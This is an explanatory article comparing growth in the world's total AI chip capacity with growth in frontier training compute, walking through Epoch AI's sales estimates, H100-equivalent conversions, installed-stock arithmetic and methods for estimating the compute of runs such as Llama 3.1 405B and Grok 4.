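# Total AI compute and training compute: how fast each grows, and whether training growth can last

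## Total compute, training compute and why they are compared

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips that do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's capacity, and Google and Amazon design their own. Total AI compute is the combined capacity of all these chips, whoever owns them and whatever they run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce one model.

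Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that collects data on the industry, showed in November 2026 that training compute for frontier language models (those near the largest scale of their time) had grown 5× a year since 2020, while the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year. Forecasters care about this gap because larger training runs have so far tended to produce better models, and because every training run uses chips that count towards total compute. Training compute can grow faster than the total for a while if it starts as a small share of it, and the smaller the share, the longer this can last. Estimating how long requires comparable figures for the two, and the figures above are not comparable as they stand.

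### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed at which a chip, or a building full of chips, can compute is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introductory series on the subject, compares a number of operations to a distance, which takes more or less time to cover depending on the vehicle. Many texts write "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either quantity, which can confuse newcomers.

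Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This stage consists largely of inference, but its operations still count as training compute when they contribute to the released model.

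Because chips differ widely in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the industry used most in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that figure. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

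H100e is calculated from specification sheets and counts only arithmetic. Serving a model to users also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market, limiting its arithmetic power to comply with US export rules but giving it a lot of memory bandwidth. About 1.5 million H20s add up to only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* rates the chip as arguably stronger than the H100 for inference. Growth rates also depend on what is measured. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6× in a year, against 2.6× for 8-bit compute. H100e is a better guide to how chips perform in training, which is what matters for the comparison here.

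To get from a capacity to an amount, multiply by time, and allow for the fact that chips never sustain their peak speed:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main phase of training at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Take an invented run on 100,000 H100s that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 30% utilisation. Suppose that it uses 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second, half the 8-bit figure. Then

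100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.30 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

It is easy to use the wrong number format. Someone who started from "100,000 H100e" and used the 8-bit peak with the same utilisation would get 5.1 × 10²⁶, twice the right answer.

### From all the world's chips to one training run

The largest quantity in the comparison is the capacity of all AI chips sold to date, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the average chip had a capacity of about one H100e. This is a coincidence, and the average will rise as stronger chips replace weaker ones.

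AI chips start operating some time after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months from delivery, and by late that year it took only weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, which adds to the lag. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag between sale and use is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The extra three months lower the estimate by about 25% because the stock of chips is growing so fast.

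A single frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models near the largest scale of its time, has access to only some of the operating chips. OpenAI, for example, had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. A developer uses some of its chips to serve customers and the rest for research. Research compute covers experiments, generating artificial training data, training runs for models that are never released, and the final training run that produces the released model. Training compute, as measured in the 5× figure, is the compute used in that final run alone. Final runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of spending on research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined.

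Those percentages cover about a year of spending, but a run can use a much larger share of chips while it lasts. A run that occupies 40% of a developer's research chips for three months uses only 10% of the year's research compute. The useful measure for comparing a run with the world's chips is therefore its run share, the fraction of the world's installed capacity that the run occupies while it lasts. If the world had 10 million H100e installed during the 100,000-chip run above, its run share would be 1%.

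The company that uses AI compute is not always the one that owns it. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Google DeepMind's parent company allocates it part of a fleet that also serves cloud customers and recommender systems. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e that belongs to its competitor xAI. A table of owners lists those chips under xAI, while a table of users lists them under Anthropic.

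The compute a company uses is the relevant measure for the size of its training runs, but it isn't always clear what counts as use. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service for its own customers, and OpenAI may be unable to switch those chips to research. According to Epoch AI, counting or omitting such capacity changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10% to 25%.

### Installed stock and new capacity

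The installed stock is all the capacity accumulated up to a date, while new capacity is what one period adds, such as the chips sold in a quarter. The 2.5× figure describes growth in new capacity. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions have grown by about that factor each year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. The installed stock can grow faster or slower than new capacity does.

Suppose yearly additions of computing capacity grow 2.5× a year, from 1 unit to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6. If nothing existed before, the stock is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 units, so it grows by 3.5×, 2.8× and 2.6×. If 10 units already existed, the same additions make the stock grow by only 1.2×, 1.5× and 1.8×. In both cases the stock's growth approaches 2.5× a year, but only if additions keep growing at that rate for long enough. The industry in 2025 looked more like the first case. Epoch AI estimates that the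 stock roughly tripled that year, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7× over the year before. An older Epoch AI estimate, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3× a year since 2019, measures growth in the stock, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.5× growth in additions.

Growth this fast also means that old chips make up little of the total. A stock that grows 2.5× a year was 16% of its present size two years ago, so 84% of it is less than two years old. Epoch AI makes no explicit allowance for retired chips, but the resulting error is probably small because old chips are such a small share.

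### Converting growth rates

Sources state growth as a yearly factor, as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the conversion is a logarithm:

OOM per year = log₁₀(yearly factor)

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ log₁₀(yearly factor)

For 5× a year, log₁₀(5) is 0.70, and 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699 gives 5.2 months.

| Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOM per year |
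|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 24.7 months | 0.15 |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

Doubling times can make a large difference in growth look small. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every nine months grows about 16-fold, while one that doubles every 5.2 months grows about 125-fold.

### A part inside a whole

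The capacity behind the largest training run equals the world's installed capacity multiplied by the run share. The run's capacity therefore grows by the total's growth factor times the share's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of AI's near future, applied this relation to a whole company. It projected that the world's compute would grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share 1.5× a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4× a year.

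If the compute used for frontier training runs grows as fast as total compute, each run's share of the total (the run share) stays constant, and training growth can last as long as total growth. If training compute grows faster, the run share rises, but it must stay well below 100% because developers also need chips for experiments and paying users, and their competitors need chips too. The headroom is how much the run share can still rise before it reaches a limit. Once the headroom is gone, training compute can grow no faster than total compute, so its growth slows unless the total speeds up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also concludes that frontier training compute can outpace the total only by taking a larger fraction of it, and that "this cannot go on indefinitely".

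That much follows from arithmetic, but the timing is disputed. Epoch AI illustrates this with a deliberately naive example that uses companies instead of training runs. In it, two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

A training run's share of the world's AI compute can rise because its developer acquires a larger share of the world's chips or because the developer devotes a larger share of its own chips to the run. A developer whose total stock of chips is growing more slowly than before may therefore keep enlarging its training runs at the old pace for some time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this point about the effect of construction delays.

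Longer runs complicate the argument because it compares two capacities, while training compute is an amount that also depends on how long the run lasts. If a developer keeps the same 100,000 chips busy for 200 days instead of 100, training compute doubles but the run share stays the same. Training compute can therefore grow faster than the total for as long as runs keep getting longer, without the run share rising. Higher utilisation has the same effect.

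Longer runs account for about 33% of the growth in training compute, more chips for 40% and better chips for 27%, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by about 1.4× a year, but thinks runs significantly longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Chips and training methods improve during a long run, so a developer that starts later can finish with a better model.

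## Estimating how much AI compute the industry has

There is no public register of AI chips, and chip companies rarely disclose how many they sell. They do report revenue, so Epoch AI uses it to estimate the number of chips sold. Its AI Chip Sales database combines company accounts with remarks from earnings calls, analysts' estimates and media reports. It covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei.

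### From revenue to computing capacity

For Nvidia, the calculation starts with the revenue from computing products that the company reports each quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among Nvidia's chip models and divides each model's part by its average price, which gives a number of chips. Multiplying by the model's speed relative to the H100 converts the chips into H100e:

capacity sold = revenue from the model ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

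Take the B300, Nvidia's newest chip at the time, in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI lists 541,067 units at $43,000 each, which implies sales of about $23.3 billion:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 chips × 2.53 H100e per chip ≈ 1.37 million H100e

The factor of 2.53 corresponds to a peak speed of about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The 90% interval for this row runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, or from 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e, so the last digits of 541,067 are not meaningful. Epoch AI leaves its figures unrounded only because this makes totals slightly more accurate.

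The split of revenue among chip models matters a lot, because a dollar buys much more capacity with some chips than with others. At the table's prices, $1 billion buys about 68,000 H100e as B200s, 59,000 as B300s, 40,000 as H100s and 12,000 as H20s. Misattributing $1 billion of H100 revenue to the B300 would overstate the capacity sold by almost half. Epoch AI can partly guard against such errors because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and of its next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300.

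Epoch AI starts from different data for Google's chips, called TPUs, because Google was their only direct customer until 2026. It uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, and the price Google pays its suppliers, which is about $4,100 for the TPU v6e. TPUs look much cheaper than Nvidia's chips partly because Nvidia's prices include its profit.

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's large Trainium data centres set a minimum for the number of chips, but the central estimate is based on indirect evidence and limited analyst coverage. There is no revenue model for Huawei, and according to a note in the table, the intervals should not be taken too literally.

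The table below adds up Epoch AI's rows for the third quarter of 2025.

| Maker | Chips sold | Capacity sold (H100e) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 61% |
| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 | 20% |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 | 10% |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | 3% |
| All five | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 | |

For most intervals in the database, the top is about twice the bottom. The B300's interval is narrower, with a ratio of 1.4, and the one for Google's then-new TPU v7 is wider, running from 24,000 to 78,000 chips. The Trainium rows have no interval. Adding up many rows cancels some of the errors, but not those the rows share. If Epoch AI assumed prices 10% too high for every Nvidia chip, for example, it would undercount all of them.

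Quarterly figures can also mislead readers looking for turning points. The table has exactly 125,000 Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024 and 425,000 in each of the next two quarters, because Epoch AI spreads estimates for longer periods evenly. It does something similar with Nvidia and Broadcom, whose accounting quarters don't match the calendar. The last quarter in the January 2026 version is incomplete, since Nvidia's figures stop on 26 October 2025. The total drops from 3.9 million H100e the quarter before to about 1.5 million because most of the quarter's Nvidia sales are missing, not because sales collapsed.

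### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates since early 2025, and they describe different things.

| Published | Period | Makers | Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | since 2019 | Nvidia | installed stock | 2.3× |
| January 2026 | since 2022 | five | quarterly sales | 3.3× (90% interval 2.7–4.1×) |
| October 2026 | 2023 | those in the database | quarterly sales | roughly 6× |
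| October 2026 | since 2024 | those in the database | quarterly sales | about 2.5× |

Epoch AI got 3.3× by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the capacity sold each quarter, which assumes a constant growth rate for the whole period. But the growth rate varied in the same data. Nvidia sold 5.8 times as much capacity in the last quarter of 2023 as it had a year earlier, as customers bought the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over the following year, its quarterly capacity sales grew 2.8×. The fitted rate of 3.3× falls between the growth rates of the surge and the calmer period after it.

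*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) separated the two periods, which accounts for most of the fall from 3.3× to 2.5×. The January data already showed the lower rate. Capacity sold by the five makers grew from 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6× a year. The two headlines therefore don't show that growth dropped during 2026.

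The 2.3× figure covers only Nvidia's installed stock. In Epoch AI's 2025 series, that stock grew 72-fold in five years, from about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at the end of 2019 to 3.9 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. Part of the difference between 2.3× and the later estimates probably comes from revised estimates of past sales. The 2025 series has far more capacity in chips of the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, than the newer data. Its net additions in the last quarter of 2023 are less than double those of a year earlier, whereas the newer data show almost a sixfold rise.

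Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant, meaning that a steady trend with ordinary quarterly variation could have produced the same pattern. The data cover only about ten quarters, and sales come in waves. Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had not recorded any Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so the data may end in a lull between generations.

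Growth also varied widely in earlier quarters. When the first Blackwell chips arrived in late 2024, the computing capacity that Nvidia sold rose 49% in one quarter, a pace of 4.9× a year. Two quarters later, the quarterly increase was 12%, or 1.6× a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar bought also grew unevenly, barely changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Blackwell took over most new spending.

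One later figure is evidence against a slowdown. Epoch AI's research page *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Two million H100e is about half of what all five makers had sold a year earlier. But the figure covers only one supplier in one quarter, and TPU shipments, like Nvidia's sales, come in waves.

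### Why the stock can grow faster than sales

The 3.3× estimate, like the 2.5× one, is a growth rate of quarterly sales, although the page with the 3.3× figure describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity". Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, an article about Stanford University's AI Index 2026, repeats the figure as growth in the world's AI computing capacity. Training runs use both old and new chips, so the relevant comparison is with growth in the installed stock.

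After a surge in sales, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for some years. Suppose that additions rise sixfold in one year, roughly as they did in 2023, and by 2.5× in each year after that:

| Year | Added | Stock at end of year | Growth of additions | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6× | 7× |
| 3 | 15 | 22 | 2.5× | 3.1× |
| 4 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.5× | 2.7× |

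Someone who applied 2.5× to the stock of 7 units at the end of year 2 would predict about 44 units two years later. The actual number is 59.5, over a third more. The stock's growth over the coming year follows from how much of it is new:

growth of stock = 1 + growth of additions × (last year's additions ÷ stock)

At the end of year 3, chips added that year make up 15 of the 22 units in the stock, or 68%. If additions grow 2.5× the next year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 0.68, or 2.7. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the share of new chips settles at 60%, and the stock then grows 2.5× a year too. The stock grows faster than additions whenever that share is above 60%.

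The formula fits real figures quite well. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. With sales growing 2.5×, the formula gives stock growth of about 2.7× over the next year. Epoch AI's data, measured directly from all the chips sold to date, give 2.6× for the year to mid-2026. The formula also implies that the stock would respond slowly to a weaker market. If sales had stopped growing at the end of 2025, the stock would still have grown by two-thirds in 2026.

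### The latest figures for the stock

Published totals have risen quickly, only partly because companies bought more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e, in data that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. Business Today reports a Stanford figure of 17.1 million by early 2026. Both totals are below Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025, probably mainly because data for the last months of that year was not yet available.

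Combining two of Epoch AI's results gives a rough estimate for mid-2026. The January table adds up to 12.6 million H100e sold by the end of June 2025. If the stock grew 2.6× over the next twelve months, it reached about 33 million H100e. The two results come from different versions of the database, so this estimate could easily be off by a few million, but it is a better guide to the current level than the 20 million that many articles still use.

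In the summer of 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips. They expected the number to double roughly every nine months, to about 200 million by the end of 2028. They did not specify whether they meant physical chips or H100e, which makes a large difference to the forecast. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold by the five makers rose by 20%, while the capacity sold rose 2.9×. Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips than a year before. A doubling every nine months is plausible for capacity, but the number of physical chips has grown much more slowly.

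### Delays, retirements and missing makers

Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Providing enough data-centre capacity for them can be difficult. The B300 chips from the third quarter of 2025 alone have a combined rated power of about 0.76 gigawatts. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so these needed about 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

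A constant delay lowers the amount of capacity in operation but not its growth rate, so a changing delay is the bigger problem for the comparison with training. If the delay lengthened from three months to six over a year in which the stock of chips sold grew 2.5×, operating capacity would grow only 2.0×. A shortening delay would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI allows for some delay between Nvidia's sales and OpenAI's use of the chips, but its global growth rates describe sales, so they would miss any slowdown in usable compute caused by a shortage of power or buildings.

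Retired chips affect the estimate less. Companies generally run AI chips for several years, although exact lifetimes are disputed. In a stock that grows 2.5× a year, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of everything sold so far. If the stock grew only 1.4× a year, they would make up 26%, and ignoring retirements would be a serious error.

The five makers supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so smaller companies missing from the database cannot change the total by much. If the smaller companies' share stays constant, omitting them doesn't affect the estimated growth rate.

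A bigger problem is that the data start at different times for different companies. Nvidia's figures begin in 2022 and Google's near the end of that year, but those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI does not correct for this because those three companies made up less than 10% of the total as of early 2024, and it expects the effect on the growth rate to be minimal. Their share of the accumulated total was indeed about 9%, but the 3.3× trend uses quarterly sales, and they supplied about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. Some of the jump in that quarter appears only because the data leave out their earlier sales.

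Adding up the table, the stock grows 4.4× during 2024 with all five makers and 3.6× with Nvidia and Google alone. The true figure must be below 4.4×, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei had some chips in use before 2024 that the table doesn't count. Estimates of growth since 2024 avoid this problem, which is another reason to prefer 2.5× over 3.3× when describing current sales.

### Capacity for inference

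H100e is a poor measure of inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), written for Epoch AI, introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which also accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic inference. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the assumed workload, in which each request has a context of 262,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model has already processed and about 1,000 new tokens. The chip caches the results of the earlier processing to avoid repeating the work. The cache takes up memory and must be read repeatedly, so a chip with more and faster memory can serve more requests even if its arithmetic is no faster. Fast links between chips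 and support for calculations in less precise number formats, which take less memory and time, also raise a chip's score.

Nvidia's newer chips lead its older ones by much more in inference capacity than in H100e. The GB300, a system built around the B300, has 8 times the inference capacity of an H200 per chip, while the B300's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the second quarter of 2026. It estimates that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× between those dates (90% interval 4.2× to 5.1×), while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Most of the difference came from Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of inference capacity but only 50% of peak arithmetic. For the same peak arithmetic, Blackwell chips therefore have 2.7 times as much capacity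 for this kind of inference as the other chips have on average.

The 4.6× figure estimates growth in what the hardware could do under ideal conditions. The index leaves out the maturity of the software and the efficiency of particular models, and the interval reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of chips. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged. But if older chips, which have better-tested software, came closer to their predicted output, actual inference capacity grew by less than 4.6×.

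For training, 2.6× remains the more relevant figure. However, H100e figures understate Blackwell's performance for developers that spend more of their training compute on reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference.

Epoch AI expects the growth of inference capacity to slow. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year before, already less than the growth of the total stock. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large. By the same index, the next move, to the Rubin-generation VR200 system, raises inference capacity per chip by about 2.2×.

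## Estimating the compute of the largest training runs

Most developers of the largest models don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the other multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from July 2024, for outsiders to try both methods.

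### From model size and data

When a language model processes a token in training, each of its parameters (the weights that training adjusts) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token:

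training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The database *Compute-intensive models* contains the same calculation, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If a developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula uses only the parameters that are active for a given token. Using all the parameters of a model that activates a twentieth of them would give an estimate 20 times too high.

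The formula also leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference, and including it raises the estimate for the whole run to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### From chips and time

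According to Meta, training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, which equals 78 days on 16,384 chips. Meta's paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43% at different stages, and 41% for the main configuration with 16,384 chips. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the calculation is

30.84 million hours × 3,600 s × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 19% more than the simple formula gives and 9% more than the count that includes attention. The remaining difference is probably chip time that Meta spent on restarts after failures or on later training stages.

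The two methods partly rely on the same count of operations. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the operations counted in a training step by the number the chips could have done at peak speed, so multiplying by utilisation brings that count into the estimate based on chip time. The close agreement mainly confirms that Meta's figures for chip time, tokens and model size are consistent with each other.

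In *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the details are available, because chip-based estimates usually require a guess at utilisation, which is typically 30% to 50% for large runs. With that range, someone who knew only Meta's chip-hours would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still quite accurate. Estimates are much less accurate when the developer discloses neither the chip-hours nor the model's size.

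### When the developer discloses little

For some closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that would correspond to the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

To test this method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third too low, while the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method tends to overestimate compute for newer models, since training techniques improve over time and newer models need less compute to reach a given score. Epoch AI doesn't use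 it for reasoning models because their scores also depend on the extra computation they do before answering.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by their uncertainty. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

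Epoch AI lists 33 models that were probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the evidence for them is uneven. Nine have high-precision estimates, but none of these models is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI included these eight because of their performance and their developers' resources.

### Fitting the trend

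To turn such estimates into a growth rate, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute, as it did for chip sales:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (release date in years)

The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power of b. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws a new list of models at random from the original one, repeating some and omitting others, and fits the line again. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of the slopes form the interval. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI gives growth of 5× a year, with an interval of 4× to 6×. Over six years, growth of 4× a year multiplies training compute by about 4,100, and growth of 6× a year multiplies it by about 47,000.

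Errors in individual compute estimates produce smaller errors in the annual growth rate, because they are spread over several years. If someone calculated growth from just two models released five years apart and overestimated the later one's compute by a factor of two, they would get 5× a year when the true rate was 4.4×. But the bootstrap cannot detect an error that affects all recent models in the same direction, such as a tendency to overestimate the compute of closed models.

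The choice of models makes a larger difference. Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it ranked among the five largest by training compute when it came out. One version of the data, starting in 2020, contained 42 of these models. A wider category, notable models, also includes much smaller systems that were highly cited, widely used, historically important or the best at some task. The table shows the trends Epoch AI fitted to several groups of models in 2024, along with the later estimate for frontier language models.

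| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
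| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The highest rate, 9.5× a year, mostly reflects how small language models were in 2017. Developers scaled them up quickly until the models caught up with the largest other AI systems around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. After that, their growth slowed to about 5× a year. Extending the trend since 2017 into the future would project this catch-up growth forward too.

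The start date also matters for the ten largest models of any kind, whose training compute grew more slowly after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used little of the available compute, so developers could scale them up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP. At that point, developers began to need large dedicated clusters and better hardware. If that is right, training compute has already slowed once after growing quickly from a small base.

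The result also depends on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two unusual models that learned to play the board game Go and used most of their training compute to simulate games. The 4.2× figure leaves them out. Including them lowers estimated growth since 2018 to 3.3× a year, because they raise the starting point. The number of largest models included in the fit has little effect. For every number from five to 20, Epoch AI found growth between 5.15× and 5.44× a year since 2010.

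As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and extended the trend to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. The largest model would by then have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute had grown 4× a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ if it had grown 5×. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which supports a rate of 4× to 5× a year, though that estimate is uncertain.

### The evidence for 2025 and 2026

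The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that the FLOP and chip-hour figures are both quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

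The two figures are somewhat inconsistent. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 246 million hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ implies 57% utilisation, which is above the typical range. At 40% utilisation, the run would total only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak speed, or one of the estimates may be off.

The highest recent estimates also depend heavily on xAI. In Epoch AI's list, which predates Grok 4, the model with the most training compute is Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The next is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a speculative estimate with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶. If xAI's runs were smaller than its statements suggest, there would be little evidence that anyone had trained a model with much more than 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025.

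Even less information is available for 2026. A September 2026 overview of Epoch AI's findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although parts of the overview were out of date. Neither it nor the November dashboard gives an estimate for any model released in 2026. The dashboard's figure of about 10,000-fold growth in training compute since 2020 is also consistent with data that end in 2025, since growth of 5× a year takes 5.7 years to produce that increase.

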